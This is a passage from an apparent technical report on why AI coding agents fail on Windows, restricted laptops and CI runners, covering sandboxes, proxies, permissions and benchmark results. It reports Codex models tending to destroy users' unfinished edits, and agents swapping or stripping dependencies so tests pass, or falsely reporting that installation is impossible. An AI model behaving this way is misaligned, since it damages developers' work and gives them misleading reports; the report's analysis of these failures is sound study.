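`sandbox-exec` is a macOS program that runs a command with restricted permissions. Windows doesn't have it or `/bin/bash`. The part inside the quotation marks is correct for Windows, and the settings file before it has Antigravity in its name. The user got the same result with Gemini, Claude Opus and GPT-OSS. The agent kept retrying, but rewriting the command could not help because the harness put the same wrapper around it each time.

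The user suspected that clearing Antigravity's saved data had made it start up with the wrong operating system. That can't easily explain why two people who replied had commands fail in the same way on Linux machines. Another reply blamed a setting called Strict Mode, and another announced a new version. A later thread, *Error executing cascade step*, describes a different Antigravity fault that began in version 1.21.6. An error about unsupported sandboxing blocked every command on Windows, so the user had to run them by hand and paste the results back.

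Trying another model can help show whether the model or the harness is causing a problem, but the result can mislead. In the September 2025 Cursor thread, Claude and GPT-5 both wrote Linux commands, which could come from the harness or from similar training at the two companies. The text of the command is often more informative. The commit command from February 2026 contained an option that credited Cursor as co-author, so Cursor supplied at least that part. Cursor's instructions may also have supplied the heredoc, in which case the harness partly caused what looks like a habit of the model.

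Copilot's harness has itself assumed a Unix shell. Ctrl+U clears the current line in Bash, and the undated discussion *Copilot sends literal ^U character to Terminal* reports that Copilot sent that key before a command in PowerShell. The character became part of the command, which failed, and the model began troubleshooting a program that was probably fine. *Windows Codex app terminal does not resolve PATH commands*, also undated, reports that `python` failed in the Codex app for Windows but worked in an ordinary PowerShell window. Full paths worked, so Python was installed and usable.

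The best evidence that models use the harness's description of the machine is a case in which that description was wrong. A user of Cursor's March 2026 build had chosen Command Prompt, but the agent sometimes wrote PowerShell commands. In *Agent/Model Tries Using PowerShell Commands when Cmd is the Default Terminal*, support staff confirmed that Cursor's shell detection defaulted to PowerShell whatever the user had chosen. A model relying only on Linux conventions would have written Bash. These models apparently followed the wrong description, which suggests that a correct one would have prevented at least some of the errors.

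Users' explanations need the same scrutiny. One Antigravity user reported that switching from Windows PowerShell to PowerShell 7 let the agent use `tail`, `grep`, `sed` and `awk`. The improvement may well have been real, but PowerShell 7 doesn't include those programs, so the change of version alone can't explain it. Perhaps the new terminal could also find the copies that come with Git.

### What the vendors changed

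OpenAI first changed Codex's harness, merging pull request 2319 into the `openai/codex` repository on 20 August 2025. According to the note to that change, in OpenAI's *Codex CLI (Rust Implementation)* (2025), Codex often tried Bash commands on Windows, and they commonly failed unless WSL was installed. The new code looked for PowerShell, sent commands there, and added the shell's name to the description of the machine that the model receives. The developers tried requests such as finding the five largest files in a folder, and confirmed that the model now wrote PowerShell. This shows the change could work, but the note gives no failure rate before or after it.

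When OpenAI released GPT-5.1-Codex in November 2025, it made this specialized coding model the default on macOS and Linux but chose the general-purpose GPT-5.1 for Windows. It gave no reason, but presumably the extra coding training hadn't helped on Windows or had made the model worse there. On 19 November, OpenAI released GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, its first model trained for Windows, which became the default on Windows too.

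This is the strongest evidence in the vendors' own documents that the habit is learned, though it is circumstantial. OpenAI published the new model's scores on SWE-bench Verified (77.9%) and Terminal-Bench 2.0 (58.1%), but no Windows score. When it released the next model, GPT-5.2-Codex, in December, it promised better performance on Windows but again gave no figure in the changelog. The harness was changing at the same time, with more reliable detection of PowerShell in December and UTF-8 sessions in January 2026. Even if complaints had stopped, that would not have shown which change was responsible. Finding out requires testing the same agents on both systems.

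An early version of OpenAI's *Windows*, a guide to running Codex, offered WSL2 as an alternative with tools that "match many tasks that models see in training". By May 2026, OpenAI recommended running Codex natively by default and using WSL2 mainly for projects that need Linux tools. Wiesen, in *Building a safe, effective sandbox to enable Codex on Windows*, recalls that in September 2025, before Codex had a native Windows sandbox, users had to approve nearly every command or give Codex full access. Windows had no ready-made equivalent of the macOS sandbox that suited an agent, so OpenAI built its own.

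Cursor announced that in version 1.7, released on 29 September 2025, its agent used PowerShell on Windows and detected the shell correctly. The change helped some users but caused problems for others. In *Terminal is completely broken*, a report about an October 2025 build, support staff confirmed that the new terminal switched to PowerShell and ignored WSL settings. In January 2026 they were advising users with `&&` errors to go back to the older terminal tool.

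Cursor's sandbox has also caused trouble on Windows, where it requires WSL2, according to Cursor's documentation. Some builds still let users select sandboxed execution in native Windows. *Sandboxed shell commands return no exit status* (June 2026) describes commands in this setup that returned no output and no exit status, the number a harness uses to check whether a command succeeded. Without either, an agent can't tell whether anything ran. Cursor later hid the option on Windows.

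Claude Code originally ran its commands on Windows through Git Bash, which let the model keep writing Bash. Anthropic added a PowerShell tool as an optional preview in March 2026 and by 1 May no longer required Git for Windows. By September, most users with Git Bash installed also had the PowerShell tool enabled. Claude treats PowerShell as the primary shell and can still use Bash for Unix scripts.

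The harness now also interprets some Windows exit codes for the model. Most programs return 0 for success and another number for failure, but `robocopy`, a Windows copying program, can return any number from 0 to 7 without a failure, for example when it finds extra files. Anthropic lists those codes as informational so that Claude doesn't try to fix a copy that worked.

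## Permissions, networks, terminals and CI runners

An agent that writes correct PowerShell can still fail on a workstation if the machine blocks a command or its network connection, or waits for input that the agent can't provide. The workstation may also contain things that a training container normally lacks, such as a developer's passwords, a running database and unfinished edits.

### Permissions

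In ICAE-Bench and in DeepSeek's example session the agent is root, so `apt-get install libpq-dev`, which adds files for building a PostgreSQL driver, runs. On a developer's Linux laptop the same command stops with "Could not open lock file" and "Permission denied" because the agent isn't root, although the first message can look as if another installation is in progress. If the agent adds `sudo`, which runs a command as root, it usually needs the developer's password. `sudo` waits for the password if it has a terminal to read from and exits with an error if it doesn't, so the agent has to ask the developer either way.

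Sometimes neither the agent nor the developer can fix a permission problem. According to OpenAI's guide *Windows*, Codex's preferred sandbox on Windows needs an administrator to approve new user accounts and firewall rules. Some companies block this, and Codex then falls back to a weaker sandbox. On other machines the setup finishes, but company policy stops the new accounts from starting programs, and sandboxed commands fail with error 1385. The agent can't fix that by rewriting the command, and OpenAI refers users to their IT team.

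Read-only folders cause failures that are harder to predict, because they can sit inside a project the agent can otherwise edit. Codex keeps `.git` read-only by default. `git commit` writes to that folder, so an agent can finish a fix and still need approval to commit it. Claude Code's sandbox protects a list of settings files, and `git merge` fails with "unable to unlink old" if it has to replace one of them. On Linux the message ends with "Read-only file system", which sounds like a disk fault.

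### What Codex and Claude Code allow by default

Codex runs commands in a sandbox by default, and Claude Code does not. The table is based on OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* and Anthropic's sandbox documentation.

| | Codex on the user's machine | Codex in the cloud | Claude Code as installed | Claude Code with its sandbox on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Where commands run | Sandbox | OpenAI's container | The user's account | Sandbox (macOS, Linux and WSL2 only) |
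| What they can change | Project and temporary folders, except `.git` and a few others | Files in the container | Whatever the user can change | Project, temporary and added folders, except protected files |
| Network | Off | On during setup, then off | The user's own connection | No domains allowed at first |
| How exceptions arise | The agent asks the user | The user changes the environment's settings | Ordinary permission prompts cover commands | The user normally decides on each new domain |

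A failed download is therefore expected in Codex until somebody allows the connection, while in Claude Code as installed it more likely points to the machine's own network. The same settings can also behave differently on two laptops. If a missing component prevents Claude Code's sandbox from starting, Claude Code runs commands unsandboxed unless the user or an administrator has chosen otherwise.

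The limits also apply to every program that a command starts. OpenAI's *Sandbox* gives `git`, package managers and test runners as examples, so a test that downloads a sample file is blocked just as `curl` would be. The agent's other tools may still reach the web. Codex can search a stored index of web pages while its commands have no network access, and Claude Code's page-fetching tool works outside the command sandbox. An agent can therefore read a package's installation instructions online, wrongly conclude that its commands have internet access, and then fail to install the package.

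Companies can narrow these choices further. The example settings in OpenAI's *Running Codex safely* permit only the read-only and workspace-write modes, so a developer whose machine has those settings can't grant Codex full access.

### How a blocked connection reaches the model

Claude Code handles the simplest case well, because when its sandbox denies a connection, the command's result includes the host's name. In its auto mode, where a classifier reviews actions in place of the user, Claude lists the hosts a command will need before running it. To do this, Claude has to know which hosts each tool contacts. For example, pip looks packages up at `pypi.org` but downloads most of them from `files.pythonhosted.org`, so an agent that lists only `pypi.org` gets an error identifying `files.pythonhosted.org` as the blocked host.

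A sandboxed command in Claude Code can reach the network only through a proxy on the same machine, whose address Claude Code supplies in environment variables such as `HTTPS_PROXY`. `curl`, npm and Git over HTTPS read those variables, but most database drivers and plain `ssh` ignore them, so they fail even when the user has allowed the host. The error is "Could not resolve host" or "Network is unreachable", with no mention of a sandbox.

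Codex has at times had to guess whether its own sandbox caused a failure. In a code change titled *bug: sandbox denied error logs*, the harness rules the sandbox out if the exit code is 2, 126 or 127, which normally indicate misuse of a shell command, a file that can't be executed, and a missing command. Otherwise, it searches the output for six phrases, including "permission denied", "read-only file system" and "sandbox". "Could not resolve host" contains none of them, so a blocked download could reach the model as only the package manager's error message. An ordinary file with the wrong permissions, meanwhile, would look like a sandbox denial. The model has another clue, since Codex describes the sandbox's network access in the prompt.

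### When a block looks like a broken package

Package manager errors show which operation failed, often without identifying the cause. Pip's "No matching distribution found" on the Windows laptop is one example, and several other messages are ambiguous in the same way.

| Message | Usual cause | Possible cause on a restricted machine |
|---|---|---|
| "Could not resolve host" | A wrong address | The program ignored the sandbox's proxy |
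| "403 Forbidden" | The account lacks access | The proxy refused the host |
| "unable to get local issuer certificate" | A badly configured server | A company proxy is inspecting encrypted traffic |
| "404 Not Found" for a package | A wrong package name | A private registry received no credentials |
| "Connection refused" on `localhost` | The service isn't running | The service is running outside the sandbox |

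The certificate error occurs at companies that decrypt outgoing traffic to inspect it. Their proxy presents its own certificate, which browsers on company laptops normally trust but other programs may not. Anthropic lists this as one reason installing Claude Code can fail. `gh`, `gcloud` and `terraform` may also fail to verify certificates inside Claude Code's macOS sandbox, even though they work in the developer's own terminal.

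Private package registries require a login. Bike4Mind, a vendor of AI tools, documents a sandbox that denies access to `~/.npmrc`, where npm keeps registry credentials. On Linux the denied file appears empty instead of producing an error, so npm reports that the login failed. An agent that opens the file to investigate will find it empty and may wrongly tell the developer that they never logged in.

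A company's registry can be on the allowed list in both Codex and Claude Code, yet be reachable only from Claude Code. Such a registry usually has a private address, which works only inside the company's network. When a user turns on Codex's filtering proxy, it by default blocks names that resolve to private addresses, even if the user has allowed them. Claude Code's proxy normally connects to such a host once it is allowed.

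An agent that mistakes a blocked connection for a missing package may pick an older version, substitute a similar package, or rewrite the code to do without it. Any of these changes can make the tests pass while making the project worse, and none fixes the connection.

### Assuming a connection, or giving up too early

Agents can assume they have network access when they don't, or assume they lack it when they have it. In Codex's cloud containers, the connection used to install packages during setup is normally gone by the time the agent starts. OpenAI's *GPT-5.1-Codex-Max System Card* (2025) lists dependencies that users overlooked during configuration as one reason for letting them turn internet access on. Without that access, an agent used to a connected container may run `npm install` several times, even though retrying can't fix the error.

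The opposite mistake is to report that installation is impossible when it isn't. In an undated thread, *Codex: ping: connect: Network is unreachable*, a user had chosen permissive network settings and asked Codex to ping google.com. The ping failed, and the user wondered whether Codex had internet access only during setup. A reply pointed out that `ping` doesn't use HTTP and suggested `curl`. OpenAI's *Cloud environments* states that all outbound traffic passes through an HTTP/HTTPS proxy, so an agent that checked its connection with `ping` would wrongly conclude that it was offline and decline to install a package that npm could have downloaded.

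A network probe is useful only if it takes the same route as the real command. `npm ping` contacts the registry that npm is configured to use, so it is a better test before `npm install` than `ping` or a web search. But success with one program doesn't guarantee success with another. Another thread, *Codex internet access not working*, describes tests that failed with the error "ENETUNREACH" even though internet access was on. According to a reply, web requests from Node.js had to be configured to use the proxy.

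A refusal may also not be final if someone is available to approve the command. Under Codex's usual local settings, the agent can request approval for a command that needs the network, so it should ask before reporting "no internet access". If the user has turned off approval requests, the agent is right to report this without asking. An automated training run normally has nobody to ask, so the model gets no practice in telling these situations apart unless the designers simulate a user.

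The forum threads are evidence that these failures happen but give little indication of how often. *Engineering Pitfalls in AI Coding Tools* (Zhang, Uddin and colleagues, 2026) classifies 3,864 bug reports about Claude Code, Codex and Gemini CLI (Google's terminal agent) that developers had closed by 12 December 2025. It traces 103 to networks, proxies or VPNs and 85 to insufficient permissions. These are mostly faults in the products, and some network failures may have involved the harness's connection to its own model. The study also excludes reports caused by users' configuration errors, so it would seldom count an agent that misread a correctly working company proxy.

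### Terminals

Many command-line programs pause for user input. `npm init` prompts for a project name, `ssh` prompts for confirmation before trusting a new server, and `git commit` without a message opens a text editor. In a prepared container, the agent may never encounter these prompts because the container's builders have already created the project, supplied the settings and replaced the interactive pager. On a workstation, the command waits for input until the harness's time limit expires.

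Other commands are meant to run until someone stops them. `npm run dev` usually starts a web server and keeps it running. If the harness stops it after two minutes, the agent sees a timeout and may start debugging a server that was working. A test runner in watch mode, which reruns tests whenever a file changes, can cause the same problem.

The sandbox can also cause a hang. Jest, a JavaScript test runner, can track files with a program called watchman, which Anthropic lists as incompatible with Claude Code's sandbox. A test suite that finished in the training container may therefore hang on a developer's laptop. The agent could easily mistake this for an infinite loop in the code it has just changed.

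Zhang and colleagues attributed 121 bugs to timeouts, 95 to faulty control of running processes and 29 to infinite loops or recursion. Terminal problems were the symptom users saw in 14% of reports, and failed commands in another 12.7%. The researchers traced only 10% of bugs to the model's own logic or behaviour. That figure probably understates the model's part, since they note that users rarely report a model's ordinary mistakes as bugs. Still, it suggests that much of the terminal trouble would remain even if the model behaved perfectly.

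Even when a command finishes, colour codes in its output can mislead an agent. Programs often print in colour if they detect a terminal, using invisible codes such as an escape character followed by `[31m` for red. A model can usually read past these codes, but they can break a text search. For example, `grep '^FAILED'` matches only lines that begin with "FAILED", so it finds nothing if a colour code comes before the word on every line. The agent may then conclude that no test failed.

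Harnesses also shorten long output to save context. If they keep only the end, the agent may never see the useful part. On the laptop in the first example, the warning that revealed the network problem came well before pip's misleading last line.

### Credentials, services and other people's work

A training task usually comes with everything its tests need. On a workstation, tests may depend on things that belong to the developer and that the agent may not be able to access. Codex's cloud environments provide secrets, such as passwords and access keys, during setup and remove them before the agent starts. A test that calls a paid service can therefore pass during setup and later fail with an authentication error, even though the code hasn't changed.

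A sandbox restriction can produce a misleading error when an agent signs a Git commit. Some projects require cryptographically signed commits, and a background program called `gpg-agent` holds the key. Apache Magpie's *Sandbox troubleshooting* describes Linux machines where a filter in Claude Code's sandbox prevents Git from contacting that program. The commit fails with "No agent running", although `gpg-agent` is running and signing works in the developer's own terminal.

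A sandbox can also make a database seem to be missing. On Linux, each command in Claude Code's sandbox has a private `localhost`, the address a machine uses for itself, so a direct connection to the developer's PostgreSQL server fails even if the server is running normally. Trying to start a second database would be sensible if the first were missing, but it is a poor response here. An agent also can't start a test server with one sandboxed command and reach it directly with the next, as it could in an ordinary container.

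An unexpected change to the source code in a container is usually the agent's own and safe to undo, but on a workstation it may be someone's unfinished work. The GPT-5.1-Codex-Max system card reports that Codex models were more likely to attempt destructive actions when they came across edits made by a user. OpenAI responded by adding a simulated user who made conflicting edits during reinforcement learning, and rewarding the model for leaving those edits alone. It also built an evaluation of whether the model preserved users' changes.

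Of the failures in this section, this one has the strongest evidence of being a learned habit, because OpenAI traced it to a specific situation and addressed it in training. The evidence is still not conclusive, because the fix did more than add variety to the training. It also included a new reward that taught the model directly what to do.

### CI runners

A coding agent may work outside CI and submit a change that the runner then tests, or it may run inside the CI job itself. An agent outside CI can't inspect the runner and has to learn about it from configuration files and logs. An agent inside the job can run commands there, but nobody is available to answer a question. Codex's documented read-only setting for CI never asks for approval, so the agent can review code but can't edit it.

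GitHub Actions, GitHub's CI service, illustrates the differences from a training container:

- **Images.** The label `ubuntu-latest` moves to a newer version of Ubuntu from time to time, so a job can break on a day when nobody changed the project. Each step also starts a fresh shell that doesn't normally read the user's startup file. The SWE-bench images rely on that file to activate the right Python.
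- **Input.** `ssh` has nobody to ask whether to trust a new server, so it stops with "Host key verification failed".
- **Secrets.** A pull request (a proposed change) from someone's own copy of the repository normally gets no access to the project's secrets. GitHub substitutes an empty string, and the test reports an invalid key or a malformed address.
- **Time.** GitHub's own runners stop a job after six hours, and many projects set much shorter limits. An agent that adds a slow test may see the job end without any failed test in the log.

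Many projects test each change on several systems at once, in what GitHub calls a matrix. Three operating systems and three Python versions make nine jobs. Suppose an agent working on Linux writes a test that expects the path `data/input.csv`, but the program uses backslashes on Windows. The three Windows jobs would all fail if they finished. By default, though, GitHub cancels the unfinished jobs as soon as one fails, so the agent may see one failure and eight cancellations, with no evidence that the code works on Linux.

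Agents also change the files that define these jobs. *When AI Agents Touch CI/CD Configurations* (2026) examined 33,596 pull requests by five coding agents and found that 8,031 of them, about 24%, modified YAML files. GitHub Actions workflows are written in YAML, but projects also use YAML for many other things, so the share that changed CI configuration is smaller.

*Reliability of AI Bots Footprints in GitHub Actions CI/CD Workflows* (Shah, Habib and colleagues, 2026) counted how often agents' pull requests passed in 61,837 runs across 2,355 repositories.

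| Agent | Runs, where the repository's language is known | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Codex | 180 | 94.4% |
| Copilot | 14,179 | 93.3% |
| Devin | 43,852 | 77.4% |
| Cursor | 3,031 | 72.4% |
| Claude | 37 | 64.9% |

The table doesn't reliably show which agent handles CI best. Claude succeeded in 24 of 37 runs, a sample small enough that its true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 49% to 78%. The agents also worked on different tasks in different repositories, and the study did not compare them with human contributors.

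Shah and colleagues kept only runs recorded as a success or a failure, which removed 9,404 of the 71,241 they had collected. GitHub labels cancelled and timed-out runs separately, so this filter probably removed the runs most likely to reveal hangs and time limits. The researchers also sorted the failed pull requests by purpose, and found that 17.57% were bug fixes and 8.04% were changes to configuration or infrastructure. These categories don't identify the cause of a failure, since a bug fix can fail because the fix is wrong or because the runner lacks a package.

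Ehsani, Al Mujahid and colleagues (2026) found in *Where Do AI Coding Agents Fail?* that maintainers merged 71.48% of the 33,596 pull requests. They examined a sample of 600 that were not merged, 38 of which had since become inaccessible, and identified a CI or test failure as the main reason in 99. Reviewers had never engaged with another 228. The researchers counted a CI failure only if the change itself caused it, which excludes failures caused by a missing secret but still groups ordinary bugs with code that works on only one system.

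Each additional failed check was associated with about 15% lower odds of a merge. From the average merge rate of 71%, that would mean roughly 68% after one failure and 53% after five. A CI matrix can inflate the number of failures, because one Windows bug tested on three Python versions may count as three failed checks.

These studies all use the same collection of pull requests, AIDev, so their agreement that agents often fail CI is not independent confirmation. The CI matrix can help narrow down the cause because its jobs test the same change on several machines. A change that passes on Linux and fails on Windows has a problem specific to Windows. Shah and colleagues compared results by agent and programming language, but not by operating system.

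## The same agents tested on Linux and Windows

Two benchmarks compare coding agents by operating system. SWE-bench-Live gives agents real bug reports, in separate collections for Linux and Windows. OS-Bench has agents restore a project's support for one of the two systems. Microsoft researchers worked on both benchmarks, and the teams overlap, so the results are not independent. The best score in each benchmark is lower on Windows, but the tasks and the harness also change with the operating system, so it is hard to tell how much of the gap comes from Windows itself.

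### Bug reports from both systems

*RepoLaunch* describes how the Microsoft team assembled the SWE-bench-Live tasks.

1. The researchers took GitHub projects with more than 1,000 stars and collected merged code changes linked to a bug report or other issue.
2. A language model sorted the reports into general problems and problems specific to Windows.
3. RepoLaunch, an agent that sets up repositories, built each project as it stood before the fix, in a Linux or a Windows container.
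4. The researchers kept a task only if some test failed or didn't run before the fix and passed after it.
5. A language model removed tasks whose tests required something the report didn't mention, and tasks whose report gave away the answer.

The general problems became SWE-bench-Live/MultiLang, which covers C/C++, C#, Java, Go, JavaScript/TypeScript and Rust on Linux. It began with 413 tasks from July and August 2025 and has since grown. SWE-bench-Live/Windows draws on all of 2025 and also includes Python. In its first round, the researchers sampled 400 Windows reports. RepoLaunch built 258 of the projects and extracted usable test results from 206. Of those, 72 had a test that failed before the fix and passed after it, and 50 of the 72 passed the last filter. A later round started with 600 reports and ended with 65 tasks.

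SWE-agent, OpenHands and Claude Code could not run in Windows containers, although Claude Code does run on ordinary Windows machines. The researchers therefore wrote a small harness, Win-agent, that lets the model view, create and edit files, run PowerShell commands and submit its work. SWE-agent is the closest Linux counterpart because it has equivalent tools, with Bash in place of PowerShell. Agents had up to 100 steps on either system.

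The table gives each model's resolve rate, the share of tasks where its change passed all required tests. The Linux figure is an average over the six language groups, each with equal weight.

| Model | Linux, SWE-agent | Windows, Win-agent | Change in points | 95% interval for Windows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 40.0% | 26.7% | −13.3 | 17–39% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 34.8% | 21.7% | −13.1 | 13–34% |
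| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 28.4% | 30.0% | +1.6 | 20–43% |
| GPT-5.2 | 26.0% | 20.0% | −6.0 | 12–32% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 25.9% | 16.7% | −9.2 | 9–28% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 22.7% | 20.0% | −2.7 | 12–32% |

*RepoLaunch* states in its text that success rates drop on Windows for all models, but the Claude row in its table contradicts this. Claude 4.5 Sonnet's success rate on Windows is no lower than its rate on Linux with either harness, which was 27.8% with OpenHands and 28.4% with Claude Code.

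The intervals assume 60 Windows tasks, a number that has to be worked out from the percentages. All six are whole numbers of tasks out of 60 (18, 16, 13, 12, 12 and 10), and they don't all fit 50 or 65. According to Microsoft's *SWE-bench-Live*, a guide to running the benchmark, tasks can stop working over time, and evaluators may count only those whose known fix still passes on their own machine. That could account for the missing five. With *p* as the observed rate, *n* = 60 and *z* = 1.96, the interval is

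(*p* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z* √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)) / (1 + *z*²/*n*).

With so few tasks, the changes are uncertain too. Allowing for chance in both scores, GPT-5.5's fall could be anywhere from roughly 1 to 25 points. Claude's change could be anywhere from an 11-point fall to a 14-point rise, so its score may have dropped like the others. Its lead over GPT-5.5 on Windows is two tasks.

Another reason not to make much of Claude's result is that the two newer models, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and GPT-5.5, were apparently tested on a different set of Linux tasks. The table therefore can't show that Claude copes better than they do with a change of system. Claude's Linux scores mostly fit the original 413 tasks. Its 16.1% on Java, for example, is 10 of 62. DeepSeek-V4-Pro's 39.2% on Java doesn't match any whole number of tasks out of 62, but it is 40 of 102. GPT-5.5's scores also fit the larger set.

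Microsoft cautions that some of the fixes may also have been in the training data of Claude 4.5, which has a knowledge cutoff of July 2025. The original Linux tasks date from July and August 2025, while the Windows tasks date from January to December 2025, so a larger share of the Windows fixes could have been included. Scoring Claude only on Windows tasks from August 2025 onwards would test this, but perhaps only 25 tasks would remain, making the result very imprecise.

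### Why runs failed on Windows

The researchers read 100 failed runs from the two systems, defined 11 kinds of failure and had GPT-5.2 classify the rest. On both systems, the agents' main problem was finding the right file or lines to edit. On Windows, a larger share of failures came from not knowing how to run the project, or from writing a test that ran but didn't reproduce the bug. A smaller share came from faulty code changes. Very few runs hit the 100-step limit, so the limit explains few of the Windows failures.

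This fits the researchers' impression that the Windows fixes were relatively easy to write, but the share of failures due to faulty code can fall even when their number doesn't. Suppose agents fail 60 of 100 Linux tasks, 15 of them because of faulty code. If Windows adds 13 failures in which the project won't run and changes nothing else, the share due to faulty code falls from 25% to 21%. The increase in execution failures is more informative, though its size is less certain because GPT-5.2's proportions differed from the human ones by up to 20%.

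Missing information about the shell can't explain much of that increase. Win-agent's prompt, which Jin and colleagues reproduce, states that the model is in Windows PowerShell and that the repository is at `C:\testbed`. It also warns against `exit $LASTEXITCODE`, which would close the session. Many of the users who complained about Bash commands couldn't be sure that their model had been told which shell it was using.

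The remaining explanations are habit and difficulty. The failure labels don't separate them, because an agent that keeps writing Bash and an agent that can't work out an obscure Windows build both fail to run the project. Difficulty must account for some of the gap, because RepoLaunch, which is designed for setup, also succeeded somewhat less often on Windows than on Linux overall.

Some habits that cause failures on other machines can't cause them in this benchmark. In PowerShell, `cd /testbed` goes to `C:\testbed` if the current drive is C, so the command that failed on the laptop would work here. The tasks also run in Windows Server containers with the project already built, so a developer's laptop could easily be harder for an agent.

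### OS-Bench: restoring support for a second system

The tasks in OS-Bench come from 111 projects in C, C++, C#, Go and Rust that already worked on both Linux and Windows. Jin and colleagues ran each project's tests on both systems and recorded which lines of code ran on only one. A language model identified the lines that existed because of the operating system, such as a call to a Windows function, and people checked the results. The researchers then removed the code for one system, left inconspicuous placeholders, and kept the task if the removal broke at least one test.

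The result was 140 tasks. In 91 of them, the agent works on Linux and has to restore Linux support to a project that still works on Windows. The other 49 reverse the two systems. On average, a task involves seven files and 271 lines of system-specific code, a much larger job than the one-line fix in the laptop example.

Grading has two stages. The agent's change must first pass the required tests on the target system, where the agent is restoring support, and then pass the project's tests on the source system, where the project already worked. The second stage matters because an agent on Linux can't run code that compiles only on Windows. It might delete a condition that looks unnecessary and never see that the Windows version no longer builds.

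GPT-5.6-Sol, using Claude Code, passed the Linux tests on 50 of the 91 Linux-target tasks (54.9%). Its changes also passed on Windows for only 22 of those tasks, lowering its score to 24.2%. The best results under the full criterion were 26.4% for Linux targets, by Claude Opus 4.8 with OpenHands, and 20.4% for Windows targets, by GPT-5.6-Sol with Win-agent.

Those two best scores are 24 of 91 tasks (95% interval 18–36%) and 10 of 49 (11–34%), so the six-point gap could easily be chance. The scores also come from different models and harnesses. Comparing each model's results under SWE-agent and under Win-agent at least keeps the model and the types of tool the same.

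| Model | Linux target: target tests only | Linux target: both systems | Windows target: target tests only | Windows target: both systems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 47.3% | 18.7% | 26.5% | 20.4% |
| GPT-5.6-Terra | 44.0% | 20.9% | 22.4% | 10.2% |
| GPT-5.6-Luna | 22.0% | 11.0% | 12.2% | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 53.8% | 25.3% | 22.4% | 16.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 24.2% | 11.0% | 8.2% | 0.0% |
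| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 39.6% | 20.9% | 8.2% | 4.1% |

In this comparison, GPT-5.6-Sol scores slightly higher on Windows under the full criterion. Jin and colleagues write that every model scores lower on Windows-target tasks, but they compare Windows with each model's strongest Linux harness. When only the target tests count, all six models score much lower on Windows, and Opus 4.8's 31-point gap is too large to attribute to chance.

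The gap in target tests is more relevant to unfamiliar machines, because those tests run on the system where the agent worked and could check its own changes. The second stage narrows the gap by rejecting far more of the Linux-target changes. With Claude Code, 10 of GPT-5.6-Sol's 13 changes that passed on Windows also passed on Linux, but only 22 of the 50 that passed on Linux also passed on Windows. Models may be less likely to break Linux code they can't run than Windows code they can't run. Problems with the Windows tests could also explain this, and Jin and colleagues caution that the gap doesn't show why each change failed the second stage.

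### Paths, encoding and unfinished work

Jin and colleagues break down GPT-5.6-Sol's failures by the kind of system-specific code in the task. They used Claude Code for the Linux targets and Win-agent for the Windows targets. The bottom row of the table is derived from the model's overall scores.

| Code involved | Linux target: failed target tests | Linux target: failed overall | Windows target: failed target tests | Windows target: failed overall |
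|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paths | 44.6% | 78.6% | 78.1% | 81.2% |
| Encoding | 57.6% | 81.8% | 81.2% | 93.8% |
| System and library functions | 52.5% | 78.7% | 71.4% | 75.0% |
| All tasks | 45.1% | 75.8% | 73.5% | 79.6% |

On Windows, the agent solved 6 of the 32 tasks that involved paths (19%) and 4 of the 17 that didn't (24%), so tasks with paths were not clearly harder. It solved 1 of the 16 tasks that involved encoding, compared with 9 of the other 33, which suggests that encoding is harder. But the numbers are small, one task can involve several kinds of code, and tasks with encoding changes may simply be bigger.

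These categories also concern the project's code, not the agent's commands. An agent can type every path correctly in PowerShell and still fail a path task because its program joins folder names incorrectly. OS-Bench tests whether a model can write code for two systems much more than whether it can operate an unfamiliar one.

An analysis of 35 Linux runs that failed the target tests supports this reading. In 18, the agent left at least one file with missing behaviour unedited. In 19, the agent's own checks skipped tests or build modes that the benchmark required. Some runs had both problems. For example, an agent working on the C++ library simdjson ran its local check with part of the build turned off, although a required test covered that part. Only two runs ran out of steps. These agents were using Bash on Linux, the setting most like their training, and their failures look like incomplete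 programming work. There is no similar breakdown for Windows, where wrong assumptions about the machine would be more likely to appear.

### What changes along with the operating system

On the Linux tasks in OS-Bench, switching only the harness changed scores by about six points, which is also the gap between the best Linux and Windows scores.

| Model, Linux-target tasks | SWE-agent | Claude Code | OpenHands |
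|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 18.7% | 24.2% | 20.9% |
| GPT-5.6-Terra | 20.9% | 20.9% | 19.8% |
| GPT-5.6-Luna | 11.0% | 17.6% | 16.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 25.3% | 19.8% | 26.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 11.0% | 16.5% | 23.1% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 20.9% | 18.7% | 17.6% |

No harness was best for every model. Claude Code and OpenHands include planning tools, and Claude Code can also delegate work to other agents, but Opus 4.8 did better with plain SWE-agent than with Claude Code. Sonnet 5 solved no Windows tasks, even though its figures pool two runs and count a task as solved if either run solved it.

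Since harnesses matter this much on Linux, some of the Windows gap could come from Win-agent, even though its tools match SWE-agent's. SWE-agent has been used and revised for years, while Win-agent is new and deliberately minimal. SWE-agent's prompt also tells the agent to review its changes and rerun its reproduction script after it first submits its work, a step missing from Win-agent's prompt.

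The tasks also differ. SWE-bench-Live describes its Windows set as a test of both Windows-specific programming knowledge and the ability to operate a PowerShell terminal. Its Linux set consists mostly of general bugs, which need no special knowledge of Linux. An agent could therefore score lower on Windows because it knows less about Windows programming, even if it had no trouble with the shell. OS-Bench is fairer because its tasks are about the operating system on both Windows and Linux, but restoring a feature is still a different task on each.

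Differences in programming language explain little of the gap between Linux and Windows scores in OS-Bench. Go tasks, which were hard for every model, make up a larger share of the Windows targets. But Opus 4.8 with OpenHands scored 26.4% on Linux, and with the Windows mix of languages and the same success rate in each language, it would have scored about 25.5%. Its actual Windows score, with Win-agent, was 16.3%.

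A cleaner experiment would give an agent the same bug in the same project on both systems, using a bug unrelated to the operating system so that the correct fix is identical. Jin and colleagues already have working Linux and Windows environments for all 111 projects, which is most of what this experiment needs. PowerShell 7 also runs on Linux, so a third group of runs could use it there. If agents did badly in that group too, the shell would be the problem. If they did badly only on Windows, the cause would more likely be its paths, programs or build tools.

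### The missing Mac

Neither benchmark includes macOS. *RepoLaunch* reports that the team intended to test it but found no public image with a command line, mainly because of Apple's policy on publishing such containers.

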